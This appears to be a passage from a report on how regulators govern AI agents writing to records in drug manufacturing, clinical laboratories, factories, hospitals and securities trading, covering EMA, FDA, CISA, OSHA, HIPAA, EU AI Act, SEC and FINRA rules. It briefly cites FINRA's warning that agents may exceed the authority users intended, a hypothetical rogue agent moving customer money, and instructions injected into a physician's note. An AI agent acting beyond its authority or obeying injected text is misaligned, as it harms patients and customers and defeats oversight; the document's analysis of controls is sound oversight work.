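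The final version may also drop the exclusion. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, many of them objections to banning a whole technology instead of judging each use by its risk. EMA's Brendan Cuddy told Cell & Gene (2026) that the feedback clearly favoured an approach based on use, though he was not announcing a decision. At the end of June, EMA held a workshop on whether guardrails (controls around a model) could make language models acceptable. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions for the experts, including whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough, how guardrails can stay effective when the model changes, and what happens when guardrails run on systems outside the manufacturer's control.

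Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that it doesn't matter whether the ban survives, and points to three other demands in the draft that language models meet badly:

- A company has to prove that its test data are independent of the training data, but it doesn't know what the model's developer trained it on.
- It has to show which features of the input led to a decision, but a language model's explanation may be a plausible story produced afterwards.
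- It should set a confidence level below which a case goes to a person, but a language model's probabilities describe likely wording, not whether a statement is true.

A laboratory can solve the first problem by testing an agent on the laboratory's unpublished records from last month, because a model released before then can't have seen them. The other two problems are harder, but a laboratory could use fixed rules to decide which cases go to a person.

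### What the draft expects of human reviewers

The draft lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but the company must then train that person, monitor how consistently they perform, and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk, the reviewer may have to check every output. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online, thinks overseeing reviewers is the harder part, because most companies have more experience testing software than testing reviewers. A company could test reviewers by planting errors in the drafts they check, as described earlier for hospitals.

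The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. To show this, a company has to know how often its staff make mistakes today, which many companies have probably never measured.

Reviewing every output can still miss a pattern. Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool classified the risk of deviations, which are departures from the approved process. The quality team approved each classification because it looked reasonable on its own. The team noticed that one site never had a high-risk deviation only when it compared several months of results. The client had trained the tool at a plant for sterile products and then used it at a packaging site, where it looked for words such as "sterile", didn't find them and scored the events too low. This is one consultant's account, and he doesn't name the client. But it suggests that comparing results by site, product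 and month, as well as reviewing them one at a time, would be an easy check for agents' writes too.

### Automatic release in clinical laboratories

Clinical laboratories have let software release results without a person for many years. The software follows fixed rules. For example, it might release a potassium result only if:

- the day's quality-control samples were within range;
- the instrument raised no warning, such as one for broken blood cells, which leak potassium and make the reading too high;
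- the result is between 3.0 and 6.0;
- it differs from the patient's previous result by less than 1.0.

If any condition fails, a technologist reviews the result. This arrangement gives standing permission to write results that physicians act on, so it is the closest precedent for an agent that releases results.

Laboratories can validate such rules thoroughly. Four conditions that each pass or fail give 16 combinations, and staff can test all of them. They can also test results near the limits (2.9, 3.0, 6.0 and 6.1), a patient with no previous result and a value in the wrong unit. If somebody changes a limit, staff can repeat the tests in an afternoon.

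An agent that made the same decision might also read the physician's note, the sample's history and a customer's comment. This could help, for example if the note gives the reason a patient's potassium has risen so quickly. But a note might also contain an injected instruction, and the laboratory cannot test every possible note, so it would have to estimate the agent's error rate from a sample. At 1,000 results a day, it would need a month to collect the 30,000 error-free cases needed to show a rate below one in 10,000. It would have to start again if the model changed.

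A laboratory could avoid most of this by using the fixed rules to release results and letting the agent only hold them back. The agent's mistakes would then delay results rather than release them wrongly. A delay can still harm a patient with a dangerous potassium level, so each hold would need a time limit. An agent could also propose new rules for staff to validate before use.

### The 2025 principles for AI in factories

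Factories outside medicine have no equivalent of Part 11 for their production records in general. The most specific advice on AI is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from nine cybersecurity and security agencies in seven countries, led by the US agency CISA and its Australian counterpart. It covers operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. The advice is written for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water plants, but much of it would suit any factory.

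The agencies warn that language models can invent plausible data, and conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT. They also describe where companies typically use AI, with levels numbered much as in ISA-95:

| Level | Equipment or software | Typical or possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Source of data for training models |
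| 1 | Controllers for one process or line | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Early warnings of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the MES | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business systems | Language models and agents that improve workflows, often using data copied from the plant |

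Language models appear only at the top of this table. The table describes typical practice and doesn't forbid anything, but an agent that changes a batch's status in the MES works one level below where the agencies expect language models. The agents on Köhle and colleagues' simulated assembly line worked at a still lower level because they called machine functions directly.

CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can grow before anybody notices. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI system but the system has no permanent connection back in. An agent could then recommend a new temperature, and an engineer would put it through the plant's usual change procedure. This would prevent most of the accidental and malicious writes described earlier, but it would also prevent the quick responses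 to faults that make agents attractive.

The system that Vyas and colleagues tested has a conventional fallback, which fits the agencies' advice, but no person approved the agent's actions. Requiring approval would be hard because a plant with a stuck valve may not have time to wait for it.

The agencies also want logs to identify AI separately from people and ordinary machines. They want operators to set a performance level below which the plant returns to conventional control. The document states that it imposes no requirements and doesn't override existing law.

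### Binding rules on machines and processes

Safety law deals with physical danger, so it doesn't cover most of what an agent might write in a factory. It may apply to an agent that changes a press's speed, but it doesn't apply to one that marks a chair as ready for delivery.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, mainly concerns manufacturers, who have to show that a machine is safe before they sell it. But a factory that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. A digital change that the manufacturer didn't foresee can count as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk so that the machine needs further protection. Letting an agent set a press's speed within limits that the press enforces probably wouldn't count, but letting it change those limits might.

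In the US, plants that handle large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals must follow a process-safety rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Before changing the process, its equipment or its procedures, the employer must assess the effect on safety and get the change authorised, unless it is a like-for-like replacement. Suppose the approved range for a reactor is 75 to 85 °C. An agent can move the set point from 80 to 82 °C without a new assessment because this is normal operation within the approved range. Changing the recipe to 180 °C would change the process, and the employer would be responsible if the agent did so without the required assessment.

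The employer can also write the approved range into the controller, which will then reject 180.

### Who checks, and how often

Inspectors visit rarely compared with the speed at which agents write:

| Site | Who checks | How often |
|---|---|---|
| US drug plant | FDA | No fixed interval; more often where the risk is higher |
| EU drug plant | National medicines inspectors | According to risk; a GMP certificate normally counts as current for three years |
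| US clinical laboratory | Government surveyors or an approved accreditation body | About every two years |
| US plant with highly hazardous chemicals | The company audits itself; OSHA can inspect | Own audit at least every three years; no fixed schedule for OSHA |
| Factory that follows only the 2025 principles | Nobody outside, unless other rules apply | Not applicable |

FDA inspectors can read and copy a drug maker's electronic records, including the audit trail, but they don't receive them continuously. An agent that makes 200 entries a day will have made about 146,000 in two years. If 1% are wrong and an inspector picks 50 at random, there is a 39% chance that the sample includes an error. If 0.1% are wrong, the chance is about 5%. In either case, the inspector still has to recognise the error. In practice, a good inspector will go straight to rejected batches and corrected results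 instead of picking at random, but those won't include errors that nobody at the company has noticed.

Someone outside the company may learn of a mistake sooner if a bad product reaches the market. The maker of an approved drug has to tell FDA within three working days of learning that a batch it has distributed doesn't meet its specification, and this rule would cover the 89% tablets. But the report would be about the tablets, and the agent's part would become known only if the company investigated the cause and could distinguish the agent's entries from its analysts'.

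FDA inspected Purolea for three days and issued a warning letter five months later. According to FDA, the company told the inspectors that it had used AI agents.

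## What rules govern agents' writes in health care and trading?

US securities law requires a broker to run automatic checks on every order it sends to an exchange, including orders from an AI agent. US health care law has no equivalent requirement for drug orders and relies mainly on a licensed person taking responsibility for each one. A hospital that wants to use an agent has to consider separate rules on medical devices, record systems, logging and prescribing.

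### When is the software a medical device?

The FDA regulates medical devices, including software, and many need its clearance or approval before sale. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January, lists four conditions for this exclusion:

1. The software doesn't process medical images or signals such as a heart trace.
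2. It works with medical information, such as a laboratory result or a radiologist's report.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations, and doesn't replace or direct their judgment.
4. It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Suppose an agent reads a potassium value of 3.2 from patient 4471's health record and drafts the potassium order. The FDA counts such a value as medical information, although software that turns an analyser's electrical signal into the value is a device. A draft for exactly 30 mEq could fail the third condition, because the FDA normally regards a specific treatment output as a directive. But the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends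 a particular antibiotic for a physician to consider.

To meet the fourth condition, the draft should show the physician the reading, the dosing rule and any missing data. The FDA also recommends a plain-language description of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, and on what data. This description is easy to write for the dosing rule but much harder for the language model that applies it, since the vendor may not know what was in the model's training data.

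Urgent decisions don't qualify for the exclusion, because the physician is unlikely to have time to check the basis for a recommendation. Replacing slightly low potassium during a routine stay could fall within the exclusion, but treating a patient whose heart rhythm is already disturbed probably wouldn't. The FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

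None of the FDA's examples covers software that places an order itself. If an agent decides that a patient needs potassium and orders it, no professional has a recommendation to review, so the agent would probably fail the third and fourth conditions. Software that chooses a drug and a dose is very likely meant for treatment, so the agent would probably be a device.

An agent that only enters an order the physician dictated makes no such choice. FDA slides on the guidance note that Congress also excluded some software for keeping patient records and transferring data. Two agents could therefore send the server the same order but differ in legal status, depending on who chose the drug.

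The same distinction matters for Epic's imaging tool, which reads the radiologist's report, not the image. One of the FDA's examples is software that proposes a summary and recommendation from a radiologist's findings, for a professional to review and finalise. If Epic's tool files the finding and books the appointment without that review, it goes beyond the FDA's example.

The fourth condition covers what the software allows a physician to check, but not whether the physician checks it. The FDA warns in the guidance that automation bias gets worse under time pressure, but reviewers also miss errors in routine work. A physician could still sign a draft that meets the FDA's conditions but contains a wrong dose.

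### What the FDA is considering for agents

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It suggests rating software by its autonomy and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Functions that prescribe a drug or start a set of orders are at the autonomous end of the scale, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes two intermediate levels, one for information that directs an action and one for actions under supervision. This scale would distinguish a draft for sign-off from a standing permission to act much more clearly than the current guidance does.

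The FDA is also considering an evaluation modelled on how hospitals check physicians' credentials. It might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The agency asks whether agents need extra oversight because they act autonomously over several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Model developers could also give the FDA confidential information for device makers to refer to in their applications, which might solve the problem of device makers not knowing how their models were trained.

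The paper changes no policy, and the comment period ended on 19 October. In September MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. If so, no agent built on a language model has been through the FDA's review for placing drug orders. Some researchers think the agency is already too lenient. *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, an opinion piece published by STAT in January 2026, warned that many generative tools could now reach clinics without FDA vetting.

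### What must certified record systems disclose about AI?

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for health-record software. Developers don't have to take part, but the main vendors do because hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments.

A rule finalised in 2023 required certified systems to give users information about their predictive tools. According to Healthcare Dive, this included a tool's proper use, its known risks and how the developer maintains it. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule known as HTI-5, drops most of these requirements. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027.

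National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that HTI-5 removes the descriptions of decision-support tools and the duty to manage the risks of predictive ones. Developers had told ONC that most clinicians didn't engage with the information. That is plausible for physicians during ward rounds, but hospital safety staff could have used the information when choosing a product.

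The old disclosures were designed for tools that predict or recommend, so they would have covered only part of what a hospital needs to know about an agent. The hospital also needs to know which functions the agent can call, whether its orders start as drafts, and how the vendor tests a new model. It will have to ask for these details in its contract.

ONC also left open how agents fit into the rules on information blocking, which forbid record vendors, hospitals and others from unreasonably interfering with access to health data. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), ONC didn't adopt its proposed clarification that autonomous AI systems count as accessing and using data, but the existing rules still apply to automated technology. An outside agent's developer can therefore complain if a vendor refuses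 to connect the agent.

Future rules may make it easier for agents to write to health records. ONC wants to build certification around FHIR connections that "move beyond read-only interactions", and names MCP among the newer standards that could work with FHIR. Certified systems don't yet have to let outside agents place drug orders.

### What must a hospital log?

The security rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. It also covers companies that handle this information for hospitals, which would include most vendors of agents. Every user needs a unique name or number, so a hospital that lets an agent use a physician's login would find it hard to comply.

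HIPAA's audit rule doesn't specify what each log entry must contain. A hospital can probably comply without keeping the physician's request, the model's version or the health-record entries the agent read, all of which an investigator would need to explain a wrong order. The rule also lets the hospital decide how often to examine the logs.

The certification rules are more specific and require a system to be able to record who did what to a patient's data and when, and to protect that log from tampering. ONC had proposed dropping its privacy and security criteria but kept them in HTI-5. They are among the 39 criteria, out of 60, that it left unchanged or the few to which it made only minor changes, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) and National Law Review.

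### Who may prescribe?

Federal law allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law". The states decide who gets a licence, and they license people, so a physician who signs an agent's draft is the prescriber, just as if a human assistant had typed it.

For controlled substances such as opioids, the federal Drug Enforcement Administration lets staff enter the details of an electronic prescription, but only the practitioner may sign it, using credentials they may not share. An agent could therefore prepare an opioid prescription but could not send it without the practitioner's signature.

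Hospitals have more freedom with routine drugs. Medicare's conditions for hospitals allow standing orders and protocols, which let a nurse start a treatment when a patient meets set criteria. The hospital's medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders must approve the protocol, review it regularly and base it on accepted guidelines. A practitioner responsible for the patient must also promptly sign each order in the record, but can do so after the nurse has given the drug. These protocols commonly cover potassium replacement, so they are the closest legal precedent for an agent that places the order for patient 4471.

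But the nurse is a licensed professional who can see that the patient is unwell or question an odd reading. The Medicare conditions don't settle whether software may take the nurse's place, and state law may not allow it. A hospital could stay closer to the precedent by having the agent propose the order and a nurse start it.

A state can also waive its own rules, as Utah did for Doctronic's prescription renewals, but it can't waive federal device law. The FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients rather than health professionals as a device. Once Doctronic's system renewed drugs without a physician's prior approval, it would be hard to fit within the exclusion for software used by professionals, though the FDA could choose not to act. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the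 FDA had cleared or approved it.

| | Agent drafts the potassium order | Agent decides on the order and places it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device? | Probably no FDA enforcement, if the physician can check the basis and has time | Probably a device, though the FDA gives no such example |
| Disclosure | HTI-5 drops most federal certification duties | The same |
| Log | The draft and the physician's signature | The order, under the agent's own identity |
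| Prescriber | The physician who signs | Uncertain without a licensed person's approval, a protocol that covers the agent or a waiver |

### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices that an independent body has to assess before sale. EU device law generally requires this assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so an agent that chooses drug doses would probably be high-risk. An agent that only reschedules appointments usually wouldn't be.

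The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, build in automatic logging and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. A hospital that uses the system must keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it.

A change to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, which includes triaging emergency patients and deciding who can receive public health services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products. The device rules may change before then, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing medical devices from the direct scope of most of the high-risk duties.

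Trading agents don't normally fall under these duties. The list of sensitive uses covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not buying and selling shares. Europe regulates automated trading through its financial rules instead.

### The broker's checks before a trade

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers with access to an exchange or a similar trading venue. It makes no exception for orders that software generates. The broker's systems have to block:

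- orders that would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit;
- orders outside appropriate limits of price or size, individually or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates;
- orders for securities that the customer or broker may not trade;
- orders from anyone without authorised access.

The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so neither a customer nor an AI company can switch them off. Surveillance staff must receive trade reports immediately, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight Capital broke this rule with fixed software that it ran itself, and the rule would still apply to a broker if a language model had written the order.

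The checks stop some of an agent's mistakes. Suppose a customer asks for $200 of Ford stock, the connection times out and the agent sends the order again. The broker's duplicate check may block the second order, but might allow it if it arrives a minute later. If the agent mistakenly orders $2,000 of Ford, the order should fail if the account holds only $500. If the account holds $5,000, that order will probably pass, as will one for $200 of General Motors. The broker sets its limits to protect itself and the market, and doesn't know what the customer asked the agent to do.

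Retail brokers also send many orders to large trading firms instead of an exchange. A trading firm that passes an order on to an exchange has to apply the checks. The rule covers securities, so it doesn't protect a customer whose agent buys bitcoin.

### FINRA's supervision duties

FINRA requires every broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the securities laws. A broker that supplies an agent has to supervise that business like any other. FINRA told firms in 2024 that its rules are technology-neutral and apply to generative AI.

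FINRA added a discussion of AI agents to its annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025. It warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user intended and take so many steps that their decisions are hard to trace. It suggested that firms decide where a person has to be involved, monitor what agents can access, log their actions and restrict what they can do.

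These suggestions largely match NIST's principles on identity and permissions. They don't create new duties, and FINRA addressed them to firms that use agents themselves. A broker could follow all of them for its own agents and still know little about an outside agent that a customer connects.

### Testing and stop switches in the EU

The EU has detailed rules for investment firms whose computers decide on the timing, price or quantity of orders with little or no human involvement. A firm that used a language model to choose its trades would fit that description.

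The firm must test its system in an environment separate from live trading before using it and before any substantial update. Each year it must check that the system can handle twice its highest message volume of the past six months. Real-time alerts must reach staff within five seconds of the event. The firm must also have a stop switch that can cancel all its open orders at once. Disconnecting an agent from Robinhood may not do this.

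Another control requires the system to switch itself off after a strategy has run a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This would stop an agent that wrongly bought $100 of a company's shares every minute, even though each purchase was below the limit on order size.

The testing rules suit fixed programs better than language models. A provider's change to the model could count as a substantial update, so the firm would need enough notice to test again.

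A private customer isn't an investment firm and doesn't take on these duties by connecting an agent to an account. If the broker supplies the model and the software that decides on trades, the rules may well apply to the broker.

### The June 2026 letter to the SEC

On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats sent SEC Chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about agentic trading, to be answered by 31 July. They asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker, dealer or investment adviser, and what liability developers bear when their agents trade for private investors.

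They were also concerned about brokers' disclaimers, which treat the agents as third-party tools. In the letter, they asked whether a customer's choice of an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's duties, such as supervision, record-keeping and seeking the best terms for each order.

The members of Congress also asked whether the SEC had approved any of these products, whether it required spending limits or trade approvals, and whether it had assessed the risks of prompt injection and of many agents making similar trades. They urged the agency to return to the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it withdrew in 2025.

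The SEC does not appear to have answered publicly. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no reply by 13 August, though the SEC may have replied privately. The source is a personal blog drafted with AI help, so it is weak evidence. According to the blog, such a letter is a request, not a subpoena, and its signatories belong to the minority party.

Atkins had already said in May that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). That general principle fits Robinhood's own agents, but when a customer connects Claude or ChatGPT to a Robinhood account, it is much less clear who has deployed the agent.

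### Are trading agents outside securities regulation?

Securities rules cover agents' trades, even though Foster and Sherman are broadly right that the AI firms behind these agents have operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework". An agent's order for shares goes through a registered broker, which has to supervise its business and keep records of the order. The pre-trade checks apply if the order goes to an exchange. The laws against fraud and market manipulation also apply.

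The AI company usually has none of the broker's duties. For example, FINRA requires a broker's employee who is mainly responsible for designing a share-trading algorithm to register and pass an exam. An engineer at a company that sells a general-purpose model doesn't work for the broker, so doesn't have to register, even if thousands of customers use the model to trade.

An AI company's activities could still bring it under the rules. US law generally defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of giving advice about securities for pay, and a broker as someone in the business of carrying out securities trades for others. Selling access to a general chatbot probably doesn't meet either definition. A company that marketed an agent for picking shares, tailored its advice to each customer and took a fee per trade would be much closer to meeting both. The SEC could clarify which companies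 are covered without a new law.

Customers' protection also depends on who supplies the agent. A broker that recommends a trade to a private customer must act in the customer's best interest. If Robinhood's own agent suggests a share, Robinhood has arguably made a recommendation, even if its terms call it something else. That is harder to argue if the suggestion comes from an outside agent that the customer chose. In that case, the trade still passes through a regulated broker, but possibly no one has a duty to consider whether it suits the customer.

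### Would the audit trail identify an agent's orders?

US exchanges and brokers report their orders and trades to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that regulators use to reconstruct market activity. On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed taking direct control of it. A new Rule 17a-26 would replace the current rule, and firms would report "substantially the same information" as they do now.

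The proposal seems unlikely to identify agents' orders. The current rule requires brokers to report facts such as an order's account, time, price and size, but not whether a person or a language model decided to trade. The SEC's summary doesn't mention agents. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal is officially published, so someone could still suggest a label for agents' orders.

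Regulators can find some of the agents' orders indirectly. The SEC could ask Robinhood, which gives agents separate accounts, for a list of those accounts and look them up in the audit trail. Webull doesn't separate them, so investigators would need its logs to tell an agent's orders from the customer's.

EU trading venues require their members to mark orders that come from algorithms and to identify the algorithm. This would help identify orders from an investment firm's own agent, but an order from a customer's outside agent may look like any other customer order when it reaches the broker. A useful label would have to be added at the agent's connection, for example by an MCP server that labels every order it receives.

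### How the two sectors compare

| | US health care | US trading |
|---|---|---|
| Before the write takes effect | A clinician signs a draft; warnings depend on the system and the hospital's settings | The broker's software checks limits, price, size and possible duplicates |
| Before anyone acts on it | A pharmacist usually reviews a drug order | Usually nobody, because a trade can execute at once |
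| Afterwards | The hospital examines its own logs | The broker's staff monitor trades, and regulators receive order data |
| Who is liable | Unsettled for agents; possibly the clinician, hospital or vendor | The customer bears trading losses under the platforms' terms; the broker answers to regulators for missing checks |

In a hospital, a pharmacist may notice that a potassium order makes no sense for patient 4417, but no federal rule would stop an agent from changing 720 charts in two hours. A broker has to block orders above its limits, but nobody there is likely to notice that the customer wanted Ford and not General Motors. Hospitals could adopt similar limits on the number and size of an agent's writes, set in software that the agent's vendor can't change. Brokers could follow hospitals and make approval of each trade the default, as Robinhood does for its own agents.

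Government officials haven't settled who should pay for an agent's mistakes either. In November a senator asked Treasury nominee Rebekah Jurata who should be responsible if a rogue agent moved money out of a customer's bank account. She declined to take a position, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress in September that AI companies should be liable for what they build. Neither statement changes the law, and neither specifically addressed trading losses.

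A patient injured by an agent's error would normally sue under state law. If a physician signed the agent's draft, the patient can argue that a careful physician would have caught the error. If no physician signed it, the patient may have to show that the hospital was careless in letting the agent place orders, or that the vendor's product was defective. The evidence for either claim may be in logs that HIPAA's audit rule doesn't require the hospital to keep.
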